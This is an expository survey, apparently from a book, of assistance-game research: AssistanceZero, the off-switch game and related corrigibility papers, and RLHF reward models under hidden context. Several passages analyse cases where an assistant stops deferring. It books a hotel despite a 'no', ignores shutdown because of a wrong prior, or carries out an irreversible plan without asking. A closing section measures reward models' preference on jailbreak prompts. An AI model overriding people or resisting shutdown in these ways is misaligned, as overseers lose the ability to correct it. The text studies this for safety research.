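For years, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the computer game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. An action scores 1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away.

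The plans come from houses that people designed in an earlier study, so they have regularities the assistant can learn. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging the foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but others, such as adding decorations, depend on the plan's details.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method in which the assistant tries actions and repeats those that led to more reward. An assistant trained with PPO could build a house from a known plan, but one trained with the basic version gave no help when the plan was hidden. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Its reward also depended on what the person did, which made it hard to tell which of its own actions had helped.

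One remedy was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. This helped slightly, but it abandons the shared reward that defines an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

Their main solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules, including how to tell who has won. An assistant isn't given what the person will do next or which blocks are right, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. The network also suggests promising actions and estimates how much reward will follow.

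To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures. In each one, it picks an action, draws the person's next action from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible plans. If the network gives a 70 per cent probability that a block belongs in some position, placing it has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40 per cent, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait for more evidence. The network gives a probability for each type of block at each position, so it doesn't have to list the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These probabilities serve as the posterior, but the network learns to produce them from simulated games with known plans instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule.

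Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant has to practise with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared three kinds of simulation with recordings of five people building houses. Simulations trained to maximise reward, including one that was roughly noisily rational, predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast, finishing about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people. Simulations that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions best but finished only 17 per cent, because small errors accumulated. The best simulation that combined imitation with planning predicted actions almost as well as imitation alone and finished 44 per cent. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising simulations performed worst, which is evidence against the noisily rational choice model in a task where the person's goal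 is known exactly.

The researchers tested the assistants on houses that were not in the training data. They compared AssistanceZero with PPO using a simulated person based on imitation. They also compared it with an assistant that had learned to imitate an experienced human helper, much as companies train language models on examples of good answers. For this comparison, they used the simulated person that combined imitation with planning.

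| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Copy of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
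| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its simulation of futures during the test and let the trained network act directly, so its advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation at that stage. The comparison with the assistant trained by imitation is harder to interpret, because that assistant had only nine recorded sessions of a human helper to imitate. It had first learned to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated sessions, but more examples of good help might have improved it. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings. They thought that method would be hard to apply here, since people can't easily judge whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up.

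Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the copy, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the copy's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. AssistanceZero's responses to corrections particularly impressed participants. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

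Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for the best pair of strategies for the person and the assistant, whereas AssistanceZero learns only the assistant's best response to a person whose way of building is fixed in advance. This simulated person does not plan how to teach. Breaking a block is still informative, mainly because people break blocks that are in the wrong place. Fixing the model of the person makes the method more practical, since it no longer relies on people playing a computed strategy. The participants also had a blueprint to follow, so the study tested whether the assistant could infer a plan, not what someone would like to live in.

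Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, visible to the simulated user but not to the assistant. A second language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking questions when a request was unclear. It would gain less by fooling the user, since the user's approval would not determine its reward, but it could still gain by fooling the judge.

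### Guarantees from 2026

Two papers from July 2026 prove that assistants can perform well under certain conditions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study games in which the person's first action can reveal the whole goal. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each player adds one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1.

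Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. Ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly put the block there, and someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time, since either position is right. The posterior for the wide shape is

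0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot therefore puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, the person cannot get that shape, and assuming a more rational person does not help.

The solution is for the robot to assume that the person anticipates this problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac first model an ordinary IRL robot that sometimes chooses the worse option. They then calculate what each action is worth to a person working with that robot. If the robot is noisily rational with β = 1, the figures are:

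| Person's block | Expected reward if they want the wide shape | Expected reward if they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape does better to start on top, so a block at the side now signals the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, a robot that interprets the block this way becomes certain of the goal after one action. The method also gives optimal strategies for the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The block game meets both conditions, but the paperclip game meets neither, because it has infinitely many values of θ and only three signals, and at θ = 0.49 the right signal reduces the reward by 0.02.

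If the robot assumes that the person is noisily rational with β = 2, rather than perfectly rational, the same calculation gives the wide shape a probability of only 0.42 after a block at the side, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. With β = 5, the probability is 0.71. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot "corrigible", meaning that the person can always steer it to the shape they want, whatever the robot believed at first. In the example, this depends on the person choosing very consistently.

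*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who have to develop their signals through experience. A person and an assistant play many short rounds. In each round, the person sees what they currently want and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best fixed pair of strategies chosen with knowledge of all the rounds.

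Even a small game, with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, has about 30 billion pairs of strategies, which is too many to check. The researchers make the problem manageable by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu of responses, each of the form "if you do this, I will do that." The person picks the most useful item on the menu, and each added item helps less when the menu is already long. Existing algorithms for problems with diminishing returns can find a good menu without checking every possible one.

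The result guarantees a total reward of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person announce a new strategy, the shortfall grows only as √T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

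The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, changing strategy rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant can use any of a broad class of standard learning methods, but it must see the reward after every round. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the reward is hidden, and a machine serving real people would usually have to infer it. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the assistant's actions must not influence them. The researchers leave longer tasks with a single goal for later work.

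The AI researcher Lawrence Chan thinks assistance games have had little influence. In *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper 7 Years Later* (2026), Chan writes that they were too hard to apply to large models and were not very fruitful as theory. AssistanceZero partly answers the first criticism, though nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models. Chan also finds it strange to assume that people know their own reward function. In a version of the game that Chan worked on in 2017, the person is still learning what they like, like the film viewer described earlier. The machine must then track both what the person believes they like and what they would actually like, which makes planning much harder. Both of the 2026 guarantees assume that the person already knows their own reward function.

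## The off-switch game: when uncertainty makes a machine defer

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if nobody programs it to value its own survival, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fetch none after someone cuts its power, so it does better if it disables the switch first. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether this changes when the machine aims to maximise a person's reward but is uncertain what that reward is. Their game is an assistance game in which each player makes at most one decision.

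### The game and its theorem

The machine is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the person, who knows this number, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the person, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

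A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. The machine's incentive to defer is the difference between this and its best alternative:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative if the person is rational (Theorem 1 of the paper). It is positive if the machine gives some probability to the action being good (U > 0) and some to its being bad (U < 0).

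For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same holds on average, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. If U might be negative, deferring is strictly better than acting, because it yields 0 whenever acting would yield less and otherwise yields the same as acting. If U might be positive, deferring is strictly better than switching off for the same reason.

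The incentive to defer, Δ, is the smaller of two amounts. The first is the harm that deferring avoids compared with acting, which equals P(U < 0) times the average loss from a bad action. The second is the benefit that deferring keeps compared with switching off, which equals P(U > 0) times the average gain from a good action. Δ shrinks as the machine becomes more confident about whether the action is good or bad, but it reaches zero only when the machine is certain.

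All of this depends on the person's decision being linked to U. Suppose a faulty switch cuts the power 40 per cent of the time regardless of U. Deferring then yields 0.6 × E[U], which is never better than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the machine gains nothing by leaving the switch exposed. The same is true if the machine treats the person as a random part of its environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on the shutdown problem, which at best made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

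The theorem is closely related to a general result about the value of information. As Ramachandran and Amir's theorem showed, a machine that can learn nothing more may replace its uncertainty about rewards with their average. A machine with an off switch can learn more, because the person's decision reveals whether U is positive. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average:

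Σ P(e) × max E[value of option | e] ≥ max E[value of option]

The sum is over every piece of evidence e that might arrive, and each maximum is over the available options. The left side is the value of learning e and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because someone who has learned e can still choose what they would have chosen without it.

### Booking a hotel

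*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveller. It considers every value to the traveller from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. The traveller has a 60 per cent chance of liking the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average. If the assistant asks first and the traveller answers correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

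Now suppose that the assistant is more confident and considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still slightly better.

A small advantage from deferring is easily lost if the assistant can get the wrong answer. Suppose this happens with probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad or the traveller says yes out of politeness. With the first belief, the assistant keeps only a fraction 1 − ε of the 18 it would gain from good bookings. It also makes a fraction ε of the bad bookings, which would lose it 0.4 × 20 = 8 if it made them all. Deferring is therefore worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε. Neth does this calculation for the second belief, and the figures for the first come from the same model.

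| Assistant's belief about the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask, answer always right | Ask, answer wrong with probability ε | Booking at once is better if ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60, all equally likely | 10 | 18 | 18 − 26ε | 31% |
| −10 to 90, all equally likely | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% |

If a person has any chance of being wrong about whether they want a hotel, an assistant that is confident enough will book one without asking. People may seldom be wrong about this, but at this level of confidence an error rate of one in fifty is already high enough for the assistant not to ask.

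The theorem also assumes that asking does not reduce utility. In these examples, the assistant would give up as much as 8 units of utility to ask with the first belief but only 0.5 with the second. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines this assumption and two others, that the person is rational and that the game is played only once. Minor changes to any of the three can produce a machine that does not defer. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating deference as a matter of degree, since a machine that fails to defer in some cases may still avoid the most catastrophic outcomes.

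### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is likely to press the switch for no good reason.

To study less extreme cases, they assumed that the person is noisily rational. With the β used so far, which rises with rationality, the person allows the action with probability

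π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

In *The Off-Switch Game* itself, β has the opposite meaning. It measures noise, so it equals 1 divided by the β in this formula.

Suppose the traveller's β is 0.1. They accept a hotel worth 10 to them 73 per cent of the time and one worth 30 to them 95 per cent of the time. Under the first belief, asking is worth about 16.5 on average, well above the 10 from booking at once. Under the second, asking is worth about 39.5, less than booking at once, so the assistant books without asking. Only the assistant's confidence differs between the two cases.

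For a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

A correction is a decision by the person that overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the expected utility gained because corrections depend on U. It grows with the machine's uncertainty and with π′, the rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. The second term is the expected utility that would be lost if corrections were random. If μ = 0, this term is zero and the machine defers to anyone whose choices are at all related to U.

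In the formula, greater uncertainty favors deference, but making a machine more uncertain than its evidence justifies also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who does this by having the machine treat its evidence about the customer as less reliable than it is. The machine became more willing to defer, but it could no longer tell which actions were worth proposing. Its average reward was highest when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. With more actions to choose from, the same increase in deference reduced its reward by more.

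Neither the normal distribution nor the exponential choice model is essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that five numbers determine what the machine should do, whatever its belief and whatever the pattern of the person's mistakes. They are the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, and the probabilities that the person decides correctly in each case, r₊ for good actions and r₋ for bad ones. The value of deferring is

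p r₊ G − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) L

Acting yields pG − (1 − p)L, so deferring is better than acting when

(1 − p) r₋ L > p (1 − r₊) G

The left side is the harm the person prevents by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the benefit they lose by stopping good ones. Deferring can therefore be worse than acting only if the person refuses some good actions, because the machine would have taken any bad action they approve anyway. With the assistant's second belief, a traveller who turns down every bad hotel must still accept at least 98.8 per cent of the good ones, or the assistant will stop asking.

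### A machine with the wrong prior

These calculations use the machine's own beliefs about U, which come from a human-written prior. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in the machine's reward model can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The machine has this incentive only if it expects commands to be informative about which actions are valuable.

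Suppose the programmers assume that nobody minds a better hotel and give the assistant a prior from 0 to 60 for its value, but its true value to one traveller is −20. The assistant expects booking to be worth 30. Asking a perfectly rational traveller would also be worth 30, because the assistant expects the answer to be yes, so the theorem holds but the two options tie. If the assistant allows for any mistakes by the traveller, asking is worth 30(1 − ε), so it books without asking. If the traveller protests, the assistant can explain the protest only as one of those mistakes.

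Carey therefore argues for machines that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that the programmers have correctly built one small module whose behaviour they can verify. Carey also discusses difficulties with simple ways of ensuring this obedience in a machine that learns values. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* is that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others.

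How easily this method fails depends on how often the person makes mistakes. If they never do, it fails only if the prior rules out harm altogether. If they sometimes do, a moderately overconfident prior is enough to make it fail. An assistant that holds the second belief in the table when it should hold the first will stop asking at an error rate of 2 per cent, when it should keep asking up to 31 per cent.

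### Obeying people or learning from them

In this game, deferring means obeying, because the person's decision takes effect regardless of what the machine infers from it. A machine could instead treat that decision as evidence and then decide for itself. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that machines should not always defer to people who are behaving irrationally.

In a simple example, a person who always wants the same drink orders tea or coffee on three mornings and names the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. A machine that obeys will bring the right drink on the third morning 80 per cent of the time, while one that follows the majority of the three orders will be right 90 per cent of the time. To do this, the second machine must disobey the third order 16 per cent of the time, and it is right to do so in four out of five of those cases.

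The calculation assumes that the person's preference never changes and that unusual orders are slips. If the person sometimes wants a different drink, the second machine will bring the wrong one on those mornings. The obedient machine avoids this error because it doesn't make those assumptions. Neth reports that Milli and colleagues also found that misspecified models can cause a machine to fail to defer.

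The same distinction explains why the confident assistant books without asking. Suppose it has the second belief, ε is 2 per cent, and it hears the traveller say no. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the traveller dislikes the hotel is now 84.5 per cent. But the average loss if they dislike it is only 5, while the average gain if they like it is 45. Booking is still worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8, so the assistant would book even after hearing a no that it considers probably sincere.

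Good's theorem still applies here, so the assistant is willing to hear the answer, but it objects to being bound by it. Neth concludes that valuing information is different from deferring, and that the two coincide in the original game because the person there is never wrong.

Neth accepts that an assistant can reasonably refuse to be bound by unreliable answers if its prior is reasonable. But the purpose of the off-switch game was to avoid having to specify a person's reward function correctly. If the machine's deference depends on its prior, designers must instead specify the right prior over reward functions, which is presumably just as hard.

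Neth also considers the reply that failures to defer might be very rare in practice. Even one failure could be serious if its effects are permanent. In another example from Russell's book, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that is confident enough in this plan, and slightly unsure whether it would understand people's answer, would go ahead without asking. Neth adds that misleading answers are common, since people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. A machine programmed to ignore this possibility would have a poor model of human psychology, and it needs a good one for other tasks.

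### Whether a machine would value information

Good's theorem also assumes that the machine maximises expected reward and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts both assumptions. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others allow for probabilities that are not precise numbers. Designers might choose such a theory because many people are cautious in these ways and may want their machines to be too. But agents that follow these theories sometimes prefer to avoid free information, because it might mislead them.

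Exact updating by Bayes' rule is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine can at best approximate it. A machine that knows that it is a physical object should also allow that its updating may go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that any such doubt, however small, can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

These objections have less force against the original game than against later versions. In the original game, the machine does not have to update anything, because the person's decision takes effect directly. If that decision is certain to be right, deferring yields at least as much as acting or switching off for every possible value of U, so even a very cautious machine, or one with imprecise probabilities, has no reason to reject it.

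The objections apply once the machine makes the final decision itself or the answer may be wrong. For example, an assistant might think there is a small chance that it will mistake a no for a yes or a yes for a no. The arithmetic is then the same as for a wrong answer, so with the second belief a 1.2 per cent chance of confusion is enough to make it book at once.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

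So far we have assumed that the person knows exactly what the action is worth. In practice, the machine may know things affecting the action's value that the person doesn't, and a capable machine may know many. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each player some private information and looked for the pair of strategies with the highest expected reward. They found that the machine sometimes does better by not asking, even when the person it is helping is perfectly rational.

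In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which kind it has. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields:

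| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A person with version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses. A person with version 2.0 faces an average of 2 and agrees. The expected reward is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The person refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking about legacy code therefore yields 0 or −1, while running it without asking yields 3 or −1. The best strategy is to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which raises the expected reward to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

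If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, the person would make the right choice every time and the expected reward would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best strategies when the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, or when the machine can tell them all of it. They also prove that a machine never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows.

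Deference does not increase steadily as people become better informed. A second version of the example has three equally likely systems and two equally likely types of code.

| Person's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, they refuse on 1.0 and 1.1 and agree on 2.0. The assistant does best by asking about both types, for an expected reward of 6/6 = 1. If the person can see the whole number, they also agree on 1.1, because the average there is 0.5. Agreeing on 1.1 is right for type B but wrong for type A, so the assistant does better by running type A without asking and asking only about type B, which yields 8/6, or about 1.33. The extra information raises the expected reward, but the assistant defers to the person less often.

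More communication can have the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, the machine may be in any of three situations. When it can't send messages, it always asks. With two possible messages, it can tell the person which of two situations it is in, and act alone in the third. Always asking does equally well under the published payoffs, but raising one payoff by half makes acting alone in the third situation strictly better. With three possible messages, the machine can tell the person which of the three situations it is in, and it goes back to always asking.

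In all of these cases, the machine fails to defer because not deferring gives the person more reward. Garber and colleagues argue that such a strategy may still be a bad one, because the game's reward function may leave out some of what the person cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

The paper also includes a case in which the machine would prefer the person to know less. The person ignores what they could infer from the fact that the machine is asking. Giving them more information lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.33, because it changes their answer to one that is better on average but worse when the machine asks.

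### Options that a person cannot compare

People may also find it hard to say which of two options they prefer, even when they have all the facts. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon studied this in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), using a version of the game where the machine must first learn the person's preferences. The person sends the machine a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The machine uses the list to estimate how much the person would like a new recipe compared with their usual one. It then cooks the new recipe, keeps to the usual one or defers.

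Theorem 1 still holds in this setting when the person is rational. When the person makes random mistakes, the machine defers only if it is uncertain about their preferences. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this matters in practice because many learning systems produce a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a machine that used such an estimate never deferred, while machines that kept even an approximate posterior sometimes did.

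They then considered a person who cannot taste the difference between two recipes of nearly equal value. If the machine defers and the person cannot choose, the result is a pair of possible values, with a small penalty for indecision. Whether the machine should defer then depends on whether it judges the pair by its lower or its higher value, and the mathematics does not determine which it should use.

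The difficulty is greater when a person has several standards, such as taste and health, and one recipe tastes better but another is healthier. If the person is rational and the machine is uncertain, no other option beats deferring by every standard. This result is weaker than Theorem 1 because deferring may not beat the other options by every standard either, so the machine can be left with several options it cannot rank.

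*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that companies usually ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. People who cannot compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The paper proves that a machine that assumes complete preferences will interpret this as a mistake and have less reason to defer to them, although they have made no mistake. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem, provided that the machine's model can represent that answer.

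Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving an instruction to shut down absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so that no task reward could justify ignoring it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives its machine separate objectives, with fixed priorities among them, for deferring, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The paper proves that such a machine defers in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. In both proposals, the designers require deference directly, whereas in the original game it follows from the machine's uncertainty about what the person wants.

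### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 concerns one decision, one machine and one person. The person knows what the action is worth to them and always decides accordingly, answering has no downside, and the machine is certain of all this. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine whether the result extends to several machines.

A machine that maximises such a person's expected reward will defer to them as long as its prior allows that the proposed action could either help or harm them. The person then gets the better of the proposed action and no action, even if the prior is otherwise badly wrong. If the prior rules out harm, deferring and acting have the same expected reward, and the theorem does not determine which the machine will choose. The machine also has no strict incentive to defer once it has learned enough to be certain whether the action is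 good, a problem covered in a later section.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will defer to people who sometimes answer wrongly, or who have less information than the machine about what it is proposing. The machine may still defer to them, depending on how often they are wrong, how much is at stake and how much uncertainty its designers have built into it.

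## Reward models trained on comparisons, and the people they average over

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because it is uncertain what the person wants. Companies that train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually reduce that feedback to one score per response, with no measure of uncertainty and no record of whose preferences the score represents. Raters see a prompt with two responses from a language model and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. The company then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

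### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If the scores are 2 and 1, a rater should choose the first response with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ the one they rejected:

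loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the reward model scores the first response 2 and the second 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose the first and 1.31 when they chose the second. Each training step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the other, with larger changes when the choice was unexpected.

This is the noisily rational choice model with two options and β fixed at 1. Fixing β doesn't restrict the model, because the network can rescale its scores instead. Minimising the loss finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, so it gives a single best estimate rather than a posterior distribution.

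The formula also has no term for the rater. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one response and 40 per cent the other, the scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. They would differ by the same amount if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the first response 60 per cent of the time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model. It may be the rater's identity, the instructions they followed, something they knew, or a passing error of judgement. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot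 learns to mention it less.

Suppose 20 per cent of the customers have low incomes, and the information is worth 10 to each of them and −1 to everyone else. Its average worth is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But a response that includes the information loses 80 per cent of comparisons with one that leaves it out, so it scores 1.39 lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank responses in the order of their Borda counts, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a network that can represent any set of scores. The Borda count of a response a is the share of raters who prefer a to b, averaged over all responses b. It comes from a voting rule in which candidates get a point for each rival that a voter ranks below them.

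Suppose that 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. This happens because minimising the loss makes each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so B, which has the most wins, must have the highest score. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which imply that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do.

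The result depends on C, which is nobody's favourite. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as voting theorists have long known. If the 60 per cent pretended to rank B last, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

B is not necessarily the wrong response to favour. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 per cent rank A last. Whether it is better on average depends on how much each rater cares, and the comparisons do not reveal this. Two groups of people could produce identical comparisons but have these values:

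| | The 60% value A, B, C at | The 40% value A, B, C at | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Second group | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

B is better on average for the first group and A for the second. No method that uses only the comparisons can be right about both, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every preference-learning algorithm, even with unlimited data. In the second group, the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair, yet the fitted scores still put B first, which illustrates another of their results.

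The Borda count in effect replaces each rater's values with percentiles, so a low-income student's urgent need for information about grants counts for little more than another student's mild annoyance. Asking raters for numerical values and fitting their average would avoid this, if one person's 10 means the same as another's. But it would also give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Hidden context is generally harmless when it adds the same kind of random noise to every response, as when a tired rater judges all of them a little erratically, because the scores still rank the responses by their average value.

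### Scoring responses with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a distribution of scores, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the network outputs a mean m and a variance s² for each response, and the loss for a comparison in which a rater chose a over b is

loss = −log Φ( (m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The other version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. If raters agree about most responses but are split over one, the network can fit their choices by giving that response a large variance. This variance does not disappear with more data, because it represents disagreement among raters rather than a lack of data.

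The researchers tested the method on a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Raters were asked to choose the more helpful and honest response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input did not include the instruction, which made it hidden context. The researchers measured its effect by calculating the share of all variation in scores that came from differences between the responses' means. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 when they trained on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, but it fell to 0.53 on both together, which revealed the conflict between the instructions even though the model had no labels for it.

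They then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak had a safe response and a harmful one, and they counted how often the reward model preferred the harmful one. A "cautious" version of the reward model ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
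|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
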